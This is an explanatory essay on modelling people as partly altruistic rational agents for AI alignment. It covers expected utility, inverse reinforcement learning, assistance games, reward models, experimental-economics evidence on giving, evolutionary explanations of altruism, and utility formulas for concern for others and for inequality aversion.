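# Partly altruistic, partly rational: modelling the people an AI should serve

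## What a rational-agent model assumes about people

A rational-agent model is a mathematical description of a person as someone who ranks the possible outcomes and then acts to get the best one. Economists have long used such models to explain what people buy and save. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, use them to estimate people's wants from their actions, because a machine that serves someone needs an estimate of what that person wants.

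Real people fit the description loosely. Most put themselves first and their families a close second, give something to strangers, and wish harm on one or two acquaintances. They are not very consistent about any of this. A machine's ability to serve them depends a good deal on whether its model of them allows for these mixed motives and inconsistencies.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

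A preference is a comparison between outcomes, such as wanting A more than B. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When an option's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The model assumes the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

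In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) compares a certain ten million dollars with a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The 1 percent bet is worth one dollar more on average, but hardly anyone would take it. When Russell asked a class of graduate students how likely the billion would have to be before they gave up the certain ten million, they said around 50 percent. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and ten million has a utility of 1, a student who values the certain ten million and an even chance of a billion equally must give the billion a utility of 2, since half of 2 is 1. The 1 percent bet then has an expected utility of 0.02, against 1 for the certain ten million, so it makes sense to refuse it.

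Those numbers came from asking the students what they would choose, not from measuring their pleasure. Utility once meant something like pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out a theory in which preference is the basic notion and the utility function only represents it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The person can rank any two options (completeness). Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). Preferences shift smoothly as probabilities shift (continuity). Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both options does not change which one the person prefers (independence).

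All four conditions concern how preferences fit together. Russell imagines a diner who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Each preference is fine on its own, but together they mean that whichever pizza arrives, the diner would rather have another one, and no helper can fix this.

The conditions also place no limits on who benefits. A doctor who cares nothing for her own comfort might judge outcomes by the number of patients cured. If she can fund either a clinic that will certainly cure 10 people or a drug with a 30 percent chance of curing 50, she maximises expected utility by funding the drug, which would cure 15 people on average. Russell writes that it is perfectly rational to want a life of self-denial. The economist Peter Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, complains that rationality in this branch of theory has become "little more than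 a structural consistency criterion". He has a point, because a consistent sadist would also count as rational under these conditions.

The theory has a reputation for selfishness because economists added an assumption of self-interest, which the mathematics does not require. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest.

### Own well-being, overall utility and choice

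The best-known attack on Edgeworth's principle is *Rational Fools*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1977). Sen observed that economists give a person one preference ranking and use it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually do. He wrote that someone with no use for the differences between these "must be a bit of a fool".

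An AI designed to help a person must distinguish at least three things about them. Their own well-being is how well their life goes, leaving out their concern for anyone else. Their overall utility combines that well-being with whatever they care about in other people's lives. Their choice is what they do, and it is the only one of the three an observer can see.

Suppose a parent and a child have one meal between them. The parent counts each unit of the child's well-being as worth 0.8 of a unit of their own; this figure is the parent's altruism weight, written λ. With made-up but reasonable numbers, the options look like this:

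| | Parent's own well-being | Child's well-being | Parent's overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent eats | 10 | 2 | 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 |
| Child eats | 4 | 12 | 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6 |

When the parent skips the meal, their own well-being falls by 6 but their overall utility rises by 2. A household robot that assumed the choice was best for the parent's own well-being would wrongly conclude that the parent was not hungry, and might order less food next week.

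Inferring overall utility from the choice works better that evening but fails the next, when the parent wrongly believes that the child ate at school and finishes the plate. The parent still cares about the child just as much. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) gives a similar example from chess, in which a machine that sees a player make a losing move and assumes perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. Even a choice made without any mistake can leave the motive unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) describes a driver who slows down where children are playing, both for their sake and to avoid a conviction for reckless driving. Her speed is the same whichever motive made her slow down.

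The distinction between own well-being and overall utility is less clear than it looks in the table. Russell, who makes the same distinction, notes considerable dispute about whether the two can be neatly separated. A parent whose child goes hungry may lie awake all night, which reduces the parent's own well-being, so the 10 in the top row should be somewhat lower. But even if it is 8, giving the meal away still lowers the parent's well-being by 4 units, and the parent still does it. As long as people sometimes give up more well-being than they would lose through their own distress, a model needs both quantities.

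### The claim that all giving is selfish

Some people reject the distinction. On this view, the parent acted selfishly because they wanted to feed the child and did what they wanted. The general doctrine, which philosophers call psychological egoism, is that self-interest ultimately motivates all human action and people help others only as a means to their own good.

The argument that a parent who gives a child their meal is selfish because "the parent wanted to" works for any deliberate act. It would apply equally if the parent had eaten the meal, or if someone had run into a burning house to save a stranger or had set the house on fire. If "selfish" just means "done because the person wanted to do it", every deliberate act is selfish, and knowing that a parent is selfish doesn't help us predict whether the child will eat. Sen called this sort of view definitional egoism and objected that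 it leads to an arbitrarily narrow definition of rationality. Some parents hand over the meal and others don't, and anyone planning around what parents will do still needs a word for that difference.

A more careful egoist makes the psychological claim that every desire is like hunger. A hungry person wants food for the satisfaction that follows, and the egoist argues that a giver likewise wants another person's happiness only for the pleasant feeling it brings the giver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a parent who sets aside resources so that young children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will not be alive to enjoy the result and does not get much satisfaction now, because the parent cannot know whether the plan will work, so the parent must want the children's prosperity itself.

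That seems enough to refute the claim about *every* desire, since it takes only one exception. It does not settle how much everyday giving resembles hunger, and some of it surely does. Economists call the pleasure of the act of giving "warm glow". Unlike definitional egoism, this idea can be tested, because a donor who gives for the glow should mind less if the gift does no good. A milder egoism accepts that people care about others for their sake but denies that they ever knowingly make themselves worse off as a result. This version rules out the bottom row of the table, so evidence can count against it.

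### How the models enter alignment

Alignment researchers mostly use the rational-agent model in reverse, to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a numerical reward. In 1997 Russell and two colleagues who studied animal movement wanted to train a simulated insect this way, but did not know what reward to give it because they did not know what flies and cockroaches were trying to achieve. Russell and others then developed inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that start with a range of guesses about what an agent wants and give more weight to those that best explain what it does. Russell gives the example of Harriet, an airline passenger who accepts a window seat without checking the seat map. If she cared much about aisle seats she would probably have looked, so the observer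 now thinks it more likely that she is indifferent or prefers the window. Pieter Abbeel used the approach to teach a program helicopter aerobatics from expert pilots. The program ended up flying better than the experts because it had learned what they were aiming at and did not copy their small errors.

The method assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. An assistance game corrects this by modelling two players, a person who knows what they want and a machine that has the job of providing it but does not know what it is. Each takes the other into account. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. She makes two items, in any mix. A robot called Robbie, who does not know her values, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, depending on what she made. If she were working alone, Harriet would make two staples, worth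 $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each. That leads him to make 50 of each, worth $50 to her, whereas two staples would have led him to make 90 staples, worth $49.50. An observer who assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she valued paperclips and staples equally.

Assistance games formalise three principles that Russell proposes for the design of AI. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty is meant to give the machine a reason to defer to people, which it would lack if it were certain of their wishes. Suppose a machine called Robbie can book Harriet a hotel whose value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, all equally likely as far as he knows. Booking at once is worth 10 on average.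 Telling her the plan and letting her stop him is worth 18, because there is a 60 percent chance that she likes it, with an average value of 30, and otherwise she calls it off and loses nothing.

Reward models apply the same idea on a large scale. To train a chat assistant, developers show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores responses so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Then they train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. The scores serve as a utility function, estimated from many people's comparisons as if they came from one person. In all these methods, researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, but not always.

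*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough critique of this approach. They call it "preferentist" and divide it into four theses: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that aligning a machine with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They reject all four, at least as general truths. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the resulting preferences are sometimes incomplete. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may not prefer either, and may not find them equally good either. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two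 numbers are either equal or one is higher.

They also distinguish between kinds of preference that designers tend to conflate. Most users might say yes if asked whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but the same users might say no if asked whether such a chatbot would be best all things considered, including law and fairness. A reward model trained on the first answer would learn something about their enjoyment but very little about their overall utility.

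Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most alignment methods treat preferences as "asocial", meaning that they concern only what is best for the chooser, even though a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants. They cite Russell's book as one example, which is only partly fair. Russell explicitly says that preferences can be about the lives of others, and a machine built on his three principles would help the parent feed the child. But his test for whether you have a preference is to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life you might lead, and this does put the self at the centre. The criticism fits better where designers ask people only what they would enjoy and treat the answer as everything they want.

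They propose aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, who respects other people's interests and may refuse requests to harm them. Alignment would then depend less on the utility function, but the assistant would still need a model of the user because, as they say, it has to learn what each person prefers.

So the details of the model matter on either approach, and three common assumptions create most of the risk. The first is that people care only about themselves, or about others by one fixed rule. But a parent with a λ of 0.8 for their own child is unlikely to have the same λ for the neighbour's. The second is that choices reveal how much people care. The examples of the hungry parent, the chess player and Harriet with her paperclips all give reason to doubt this. The third is that a machine serving several people can simply add up their utilities. The zero and the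 unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as they were for the students and their billion, so adding requires a common scale that the theory does not supply. Even with a common scale, adding the parent's overall utility to the child's well-being would count each unit of the child's well-being 1.8 times and each unit of the parent's own only once.

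## How much people give up for others, and why

The λ of 0.8 in the parent and child example was invented. To find real values, economists give people money and see how much they will give up for someone else. They usually pair anonymous strangers who interact only once, because a gift is better evidence of concern for the recipient when nobody can return the favour or hear about it.

### Three games

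In a dictator game, the experimenter gives one player a sum such as $10, and that player decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about their own money passes nothing.

In an ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cares only about money takes any offer above zero, so a first player who expects this offers a cent.

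In a public goods game, several players each decide how much to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and shares it equally. If they all put in everything, each ends up with 40. But each token returns only half a token to the player who put it in, so anyone who wants the most money keeps all 20, whatever the others do.

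Most people don't play like this. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews about three decades of these experiments. Dictators typically give the other player about 20 percent of the money. In ultimatum games the second player gets roughly 40 percent on average, and many people around the world refuse lopsided offers even though refusing leaves them with nothing. Many players put money into the common pot, although contributions are often very low by the last round of a repeated game. Experimenters have seen many of these behaviours at stakes of up to $10,000.

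Offers in the ultimatum game are hard to interpret, because someone who offers 40 percent may be kind or may just fear a refusal. Refusals are more informative. A player who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop the other player from getting $8, which looks like negative altruism, at least towards that person at that moment.

Competition can hide such preferences. Fehr and Charness describe a version of the ultimatum game in which two people receive the same offer of 3 percent, and the split goes ahead if either accepts. Someone who would refuse anything under 40 percent when alone will take the 3 percent if she expects the other to accept, because her refusal would no longer cost the proposer anything. An observer who saw only such markets would conclude that everyone was selfish.

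The largest synthesis of dictator games is Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), which pools 616 versions of the game. On average, players gave away 28 percent of the money. Among the roughly 20,000 players whose individual choices Engel could recover, 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything, so the average describes rather few of them. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce the study, Zhang and Ortmann found its results robust in 2014, with the important exception that giving falls when dictators may also take money.

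Players in laboratory games are mostly students, but *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about altruism, trust, patience and other preferences. People can claim to be generous in a survey without giving anything up, so Falk and colleagues first ran experiments to select the questions, then asked them through the 2012 Gallup World Poll. Preferences differed a good deal between countries and even more within them, so an AI could infer little about a user's preferences from nationality alone.

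### Are givers consistent?

Differences this large might be noise. If people gave on a whim, no utility function would describe their choices, and there would be no λ to estimate. Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested this in *Giving According to GARP* by varying the price of giving.

The 176 participants were students recruited from economics courses. Each student divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student eight times, or eleven times in the last session. The number of tokens and their value to each person varied between decisions. One decision read: "Divide 60 tokens: Hold at 1 point each, and Pass at 2 points each." A point was worth ten cents. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out, so students had a reason to take every decision seriously.

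When a token was worth the same to both people, students gave away 23 percent on average, much as in earlier dictator games. Their giving changed with the price. These are the averages for the four decisions with 40 tokens. Only the 34 students in the last session faced the most extreme prices.

| Value of a token if kept | Value if passed | Cost of giving the other person one point | Average tokens passed, out of 40 |
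|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 14.8 |

On average, people gave more when giving cost them less. But an average can look sensible even when individuals' choices do not, so Andreoni and Miller checked each student's choices against the "generalized axiom of revealed preference", the GARP of their title. If you choose A when you could have had B, you reveal that you like A at least as much as B. You should not then choose B on another occasion when you could have had A with tokens to spare. The same rule applies to longer chains. If you choose A over B and B over C, you should not choose C when you could have had A with tokens to spare.

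Suppose each token is worth 3 points to a student if she keeps it and 1 point to another person if she passes it on. She passes 34 of her 40 tokens, so she gets 18 points and the other person gets 34. In a second decision, a token is worth 1 point kept and 3 points passed, and she passes only 6 of 40, so she gets 34 points and the other person gets 18. In each decision, she could have reached the outcome she chose in the other and had more than ten tokens left over. No utility function that increases with both people's points can produce this pair of choices. A student whose choices pass the test behaves exactly as if she were maximising some utility function over the two payoffs.

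Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the consistency rules, and most of those would have passed if they had changed a choice very slightly. Three had serious violations, and the other 98 percent chose consistently enough to fit a utility function.

To check how easily someone could pass the test by chance, Andreoni and Miller also simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. On the eight decisions, 78 percent of them broke the rules, and on the eleven, 95 percent did. The students also did better than real shoppers in an experiment that Andreoni and Miller cite, where 95 percent of people violated the axiom when choosing among eight goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games. The comparison suggests that giving money away is no sign of irrationality in the economist's sense, though not that people are better at giving than at shopping, since there are more ways to violate the axiom with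 eight goods than with two payoffs.

However, the experiment tested consistency only across choices that each student made in one sitting, about one anonymous stranger, under one set of rules. Andreoni and Miller expect preferences to change with features such as anonymity and how the experimenter words the decision.

### Selfish, efficiency-minded and inequality-averse people

Forty of the consistent students, or 23 percent, kept everything every time. Another 25 made the two payoffs exactly equal, even when they had to give up a lot to do it. Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which maximized the total. The remaining 100 followed none of these rules exactly, so Andreoni and Miller assigned each to the nearest one. Overall, 47 percent of the students were closest to selfishness, 30 percent to equal payoffs and 22 percent to the largest total.

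The experimenters also tested for malice. In the last session, they fixed how many points each person got and let the student choose what a point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. With 10 points for herself and 130 for the other person, a student who chose 10 cents got $1 and the other got $13. Seven of the 34 students chose less. They chose 5 cents on average, giving up 50 cents to cost a stranger $6.50. Across all such decisions, eight students chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when the other person stood to get more. Only four of the eight did so in a way that fitted a consistent utility function.

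Later researchers have sorted much larger samples, often with a test by Rudolf Kerschbamer that asks people to choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one. Some of the unequal splits favour the chooser and some favour the other person. The pattern of choices shows whether someone values the other's money when ahead and when behind. Altruistic people value it positively in at least one of these positions and never negatively. Inequality-averse people value it positively when ahead and negatively when behind. Spiteful people value it negatively in at least one position and never positively, and selfish people do not care either way. Fehr and Charness collect the results, of which these are a selection:

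| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 students, Germany | 29% | 9% | 2% | 58% |
| 101 students, Poland | 49% | 12% | 10% | 29% |
| 885 adults, Denmark | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| 1,000 adults, United States | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| 2,794 adults, Germany | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |

Students are a poor guide to everyone else because they are more often selfish and seldom mind inequality for its own sake. Economics students may be especially unusual. In one experiment, half of a group of undergraduates preferred an option that gave them 375 and another person 750 to one that gave each of them 400. A debate followed about whether people care more about totals than about equality. Fehr and other colleagues then found that non-economists put substantially more weight on equality than economists do.

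I would be careful with the 5 percent, though.

The test counts people as unselfish if they will give up even a small sum, so the 95 percent of Germans who qualify are not all necessarily generous. The shares also depend on the method used to group people. When researchers let an algorithm find the groups in a separate Danish sample of 3,691 people, 33 percent were classed as predominantly selfish, against 20 percent in the table. The algorithm found the same three groups in that sample and two Swiss ones: altruistic, inequality-averse and mostly selfish. Spiteful people were too few and too scattered to form a group. The mix seems fairly stable over time, since the shares were similar when the German panel took the test again two years later.

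Fehr and Charness also report a synthesis by Nunnari and Pozzi of 297 estimates from 41 articles. Converted into altruism weights on money (λ), the average estimates from dictator experiments are about 0.63 for someone who is ahead and −0.21 for someone who is behind. In games where players can respond to each other, the weights fall to about 0.27 and −0.42, perhaps because players see each other as opponents. Someone with a fixed λ of 0.63 would give nothing in an ordinary dictator game, because they would value each dollar they gave away at only 63 cents. Yet most dictators give something. The average includes people who weigh others much more heavily, along with people who follow a rule such as equal shares.

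Even a person who gives nothing may care about fairness. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues had pairs of players invest money at rates of return that depended on luck, then asked each player to divide the joint proceeds. If both invest the same amount but one earns twice the return, the lucky player can keep two-thirds on the principle that people should keep what they produce. They estimated that 18 percent of players held this view, while 44 percent favoured equal shares and 38 percent favoured shares in proportion to what each had invested. An observer who took every unequal division as selfish would misjudge some players.

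### Giving outside the laboratory

Hardly anyone gives away a quarter of their salary. *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (Charities Aid Foundation, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 60,000 people in 105 countries. In the past year, 61 percent had donated to charities, to religious causes or directly to people in need, and the average gift was 1 percent of income. Africans gave 1.6 percent and Europeans 0.6 percent. The year before, the Charities Aid Foundation (2025) found that people in low-income countries gave 1.45 percent of their income, about twice the share in high-income countries. All these figures rely on what people say they earn and give.

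The gap between 1 percent and 20-odd percent arises partly because the two percentages are shares of different amounts. A student who gives away $2.30 of a $10 windfall has probably given up well under 1 percent of a month's income. People also feel entitled to money they have worked for, and Fehr and Charness report that dictators keep more when they have earned the sum. Donation figures also leave out most of what people do for those closest to them, such as the cost of raising a child.

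Still, the low figure suggests that λ for distant strangers is small. Suppose an extra dollar does ten times as much good for a poor recipient as for the donor. A donor who stops at 1 percent of income does not think the next dollar is worth giving, so 10 × λ is less than 1, and λ is less than 0.1. But donation figures alone cannot rule out that the donor cares more than that and doubts the money will arrive.

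### Why evolution would leave people partly altruistic

Kin selection is the oldest explanation for why natural selection, which favours traits that leave more descendants, hasn't removed people's willingness to give things up for others. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread through the copies they carry. William Hamilton's 1964 rule is that such a gene spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper, with both measured in expected offspring. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the relative gains 3. Relatedness is 1/2 for a full sibling, so the benefit counts as 1.5 and a gene for helping siblings spreads. For a first cousin, relatedness is 1/8, so the benefit counts as only 0.375, which is too little for a gene for helping cousins to spread.

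Reciprocity extends this to people who are not related. If two people meet often, each does well to help as long as the other does. But reciprocity explains helpful behaviour more easily than concern for others, since a purely selfish person who expected to meet a partner again would help too. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, discuss Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's argument for why feelings might be needed. A parent who had to work out each time whether feeding a child would lead to more descendants would often get it wrong. A direct desire to help the child is more reliable, so selection is more likely to have produced it.

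Clavien and Chapuisat favour models in which selection acts on utility functions. Individuals inherit a utility function and choose the option it ranks highest, but how many offspring they have depends on their material payoffs. A utility function is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different one cannot spread. Studying preferences has an advantage over studying single behaviours, because the same preference can produce kindness in one situation and hostility in another.

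The main example is a 2013 model by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. In this model, the individuals who win out put some weight on their own payoff given what their partner is likely to do, and the rest on the payoff they would get if their partner acted as they do. Suppose helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff and adds 3 to the partner's. Whatever the partner does, an individual ends up with 1 less by helping than by refusing. If both help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. An individual who puts a share κ of the weight on the second kind of payoff therefore helps if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, which means κ above one-third.

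Alger and Weibull found that the stable κ equals the population's assortativity, or how much more often individuals meet their own type than they would by chance. Pure selfishness is stable only if individuals meet entirely at random. People live among family, neighbours and colleagues who resemble them, but they also meet outsiders, so the model suggests an intermediate κ. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) finds that whether selfish or other-regarding preferences evolve depends on how far each generation moves from where the previous one lived. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where individuals choose their partners, selfish types can get stuck in arrangements that are bad for both partners.

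In Alger and Weibull's model, the winning preference is closer to the golden rule than to concern for a particular person, and preferences that simply add a multiple of the partner's payoff are unstable. Their result therefore doesn't prove that people love their neighbours. Clavien and Chapuisat nevertheless conclude that humans can be altruistic, mainly towards children, romantic partners and long-term friends who return favours. The two claims are compatible because "own welfare" in an evolutionary model means something like number of offspring. A mother who goes hungry for her child serves her own welfare in that sense, although she gives up some of her own well-being.

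The model also assumes that individuals inherit their preferences unchanged, immediately find the best response, and know how likely they are to meet their own type but not which type a given partner is. If partners can instead see each other's preferences, simple altruism can be stable after all, because it changes how partners behave.

In the main example of *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022), two players each choose how much effort to make, and each player's effort makes the other's more productive. When this effect is moderate, two selfish players earn 0.444 each. An altruist with a λ of 1/3 works a little harder, and a selfish partner who knows this works harder in response. The altruist then earns 0.446, slightly more than a selfish player would have. Against an altruistic partner, an altruist earns 0.469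 and a selfish player 0.465. Altruists therefore earn more against either type, so altruism spreads.

If each player's effort harms the other, the same logic leads to spite, which can evolve even though it leaves both players worse off. With an equally strong harmful effect, the stable λ is −0.2, and each player ends up with 0.156, compared with 0.160 if both were selfish.

DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes everyone reacts to other people's preferences. A stubborn player could instead choose one level of effort and stick to it whatever the partner was like. Once such players can enter, altruism is no longer the only stable outcome. And if working out a response lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play as two selfish people would, without thinking about it.

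Their solution is that life contains many games, and a stubborn player needs a separate habit for each one. Habits are hard to learn, whereas one preference can guide behaviour in every game. In simulations with two games and ten players, populations settled on altruism or spite when separate habits were hard enough to learn. An even mix of equally strong helpful and harmful games produced mild altruism. When the harmful game was strong and the helpful one weak, populations became spiteful even if the harmful game came up only about a tenth of the time.

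These simulations show how such preferences could evolve, but not that they did evolve this way. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for each extra habit to roughly the lowest value that gave the result, which was at least 100 times the penalty for reasoning. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistically large, but argue that learning a new habit for every situation is a heavy burden, while the ability to reason only has to be acquired once. Nobody has measured either penalty. The researchers also assume that players know each other's preferences, although people have good reason to fake kindness.

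Another problem with most of these models is that everyone ends up alike, while the experiments find a mix of selfish, altruistic and inequality-averse people. A model by Herbert Gintis, described by Clavien and Chapuisat, fits this mix better. In it, people who contribute to a common pot and punish those who don't, even at a loss to themselves, can never drive out the selfish, but they can remain a stable share of the population.

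## Ways to write concern for others into a utility function

Economists have several formulas for a person who cares about others, and two formulas that fit the same choice can make different predictions about the next one. The dictator game from earlier shows where the formulas differ. A giver has 10 dollars, a recipient has nothing, and the giver can pass on any amount, g, keeping 10 − g.

### A weight on the other person's well-being

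The simplest formula adds the other person's well-being to one's own, multiplied by the altruism weight:

overall utility = own well-being + λ × the other's well-being

Edgeworth wrote this formula in the same 1881 book in which he made self-interest the first principle of economics, and he called λ a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Russell calls it a "caring factor". λ is 0 for a selfish person, 1 for someone who counts the other person as much as themselves, and negative for someone who wishes the other person harm.

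The formula's predictions depend on how money turns into well-being. Suppose every dollar adds one unit of well-being, whoever gets it. The giver's overall utility is then (10 − g) + λg, so each dollar given lowers it by 1 and raises it by λ. The giver therefore gives nothing if λ is below 1 and everything if λ is above 1. This means a partial altruist with a λ below 1 behaves just like a selfish person unless the recipient gets more than 1/λ dollars for each dollar given. With a λ of 0.25, that is more than four dollars.

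An extra dollar does less for someone who already has plenty. Models usually express this by letting well-being rise with the logarithm of money (ln), so that going from 1 dollar to 2 adds as much as going from 5 to 10. A giver who has 10 dollars and gives away g now maximises ln(10 − g) + λ ln g, where λ is the weight on the recipient's well-being. Giving one more dollar lowers the first term by about 1/(10 − g) and raises the second by about λ/g. The giver does best when these are equal, which happens when the recipient has λ times as much as the giver keeps. With a λ of 0.25, the giver gives away 2 dollars and keeps 8.

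This version has the opposite fault. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so anyone with a positive λ, however tiny, gives something, and the 36 percent of players who gave nothing in Engel's synthesis must all have a λ of zero or less. Including the money people already own removes this problem but creates another. If both people have 1,000 dollars at home, the recipient already has far more than a quarter of what the giver has, so a giver with a λ of 0.25 keeps all 10 dollars. A gift of 2 dollars would then imply a λ of about 0.99. The same gift can therefore indicate mild concern or almost perfect impartiality, depending on whether the giver was thinking about the 10 dollars or about everything the two of them own.

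*The Economics of Altruism*, by the economist David Friedman, explains Gary Becker's economic theory of the family, which is built on this kind of giver. The utility function of Becker's altruist includes the beneficiary's utility, so the altruist in effect pools the two incomes and divides the total. Suppose the giver with a λ of 0.25 starts with 9 dollars and the recipient with 1. The giver passes on 1 dollar, leaving 8 and 2 as before. Now suppose the recipient, who is entirely selfish, can give up their own dollar to raise the giver's income by 2. The pool grows to 11, the giver divides it 8.80 to 2.20, and the recipient gains 20 cents by doing so.

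Becker's "Rotten Kid Theorem" applies to a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. If the kick would hurt her more than it pleased him, with both measured in dollars, he is better off leaving her alone, because their parent would respond to her unhappiness by spending more on her and less on him. The parent does not need to know who kicked her. Someone watching the boy leave her alone would probably conclude, mistakenly, that he was fond of her.

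Friedman points out that the result holds only while the altruist is giving something to the beneficiaries. He also notes that Becker's formula describes only an altruist who wants for other people whatever they want for themselves. It does not fit a parent who cares about a child but would happily pay for vegetables and not for sweets.

### When two people care about each other

The recipient's utility may itself include concern for the giver. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, describe two people at dinner, each of whom enjoys the meal and also enjoys the other's pleasure, including the pleasure the other takes in theirs. This looks circular. Write u and v for the two people's own well-being, U and V for their overall utility, and a and b for the weight each puts on the other's overall utility:

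U = u + aV
V = v + bU

Replacing V in the first line with v + bU gives U = u + av + abU. Collecting the U terms on one side gives (1 − ab)U = u + av, so

U = (u + av) / (1 − ab)
V = (v + bu) / (1 − ab)

If u is 10, v is 5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, then U is 12.5/0.8, or about 15.6, and V is 9/0.8, or about 11.3.

The product ab has to stay below 1 because each round of pleasure at the other's pleasure is ab times as large as the round before. With ab at 0.2, the rounds are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, and they add up to 1.25. With ab at 1, the rounds never shrink and the total is infinite. Above 1, the formula still produces a number, but the result is absurd. If a and b are both 1.2, for example, then 1 − ab is −0.44, and any improvement in either person's well-being lowers the overall utility of both. For two partial altruists, ab is always below 1 because both weights are. For a parent with an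 a of 1.5, ab is below 1 if the child's b is less than two-thirds.

The circularity makes no difference to choices between outcomes that affect only these two people. Dividing by a positive constant does not change which outcome ranks highest, so the first person acts as if maximising u + av, the simple formula with λ equal to a. In the 10-dollar example, a giver with an a of 0.25 passes on 2 dollars however much the recipient cares about them. But the constant makes both utilities larger, which causes trouble for anyone who adds them across people.

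Caring about someone's overall utility, rather than only their own well-being, can mean giving weight to a third person. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.8 on her son's overall utility, and he puts a weight of 0.5 on the well-being of a friend she has never met. Ann then puts a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the friend's well-being. If she cared only about her son's own well-being, that weight would be zero.

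Simon and colleagues report that David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued in 2009 for using only each person's own well-being, to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Simon and colleagues prefer the mutual version because they think it better captures what caring about someone means. They prove that in most cases it reduces to the simpler one, even with curved functions and more than two people. Their additive version requires the two people to agree on which improvements are equal in size. If the recipient thinks that going from 2 dollars to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 8, the giver must think so too. Their definition of altruism excludes anyone who sometimes prefers another person to do worse, so it leaves out envy.

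### Disliking inequality

Envy is central to the model that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed. For two people it is:

utility = own money − α × (how far behind one is) − β × (how far ahead one is)

Only one of the penalties applies at a time, because a person cannot be both ahead and behind. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

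A giver with a β of 0.6 who keeps all 10 dollars has a utility of 10 − 6 = 4. Giving away a dollar costs 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 1.2, so the giver keeps giving until each person has 5. With a β of 0.4, narrowing the gap by 2 is worth only 0.8, so the giver keeps everything. Nobody gives more than half, because they would then have less than the other person. The model therefore predicts a gift of half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

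The same formula explains why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. If someone with an α of 1 accepts 2 dollars out of 10, their utility is 2 − 6 = −4. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and gives this person a utility of 0, so they refuse. They accept only offers of at least 3.33 dollars.

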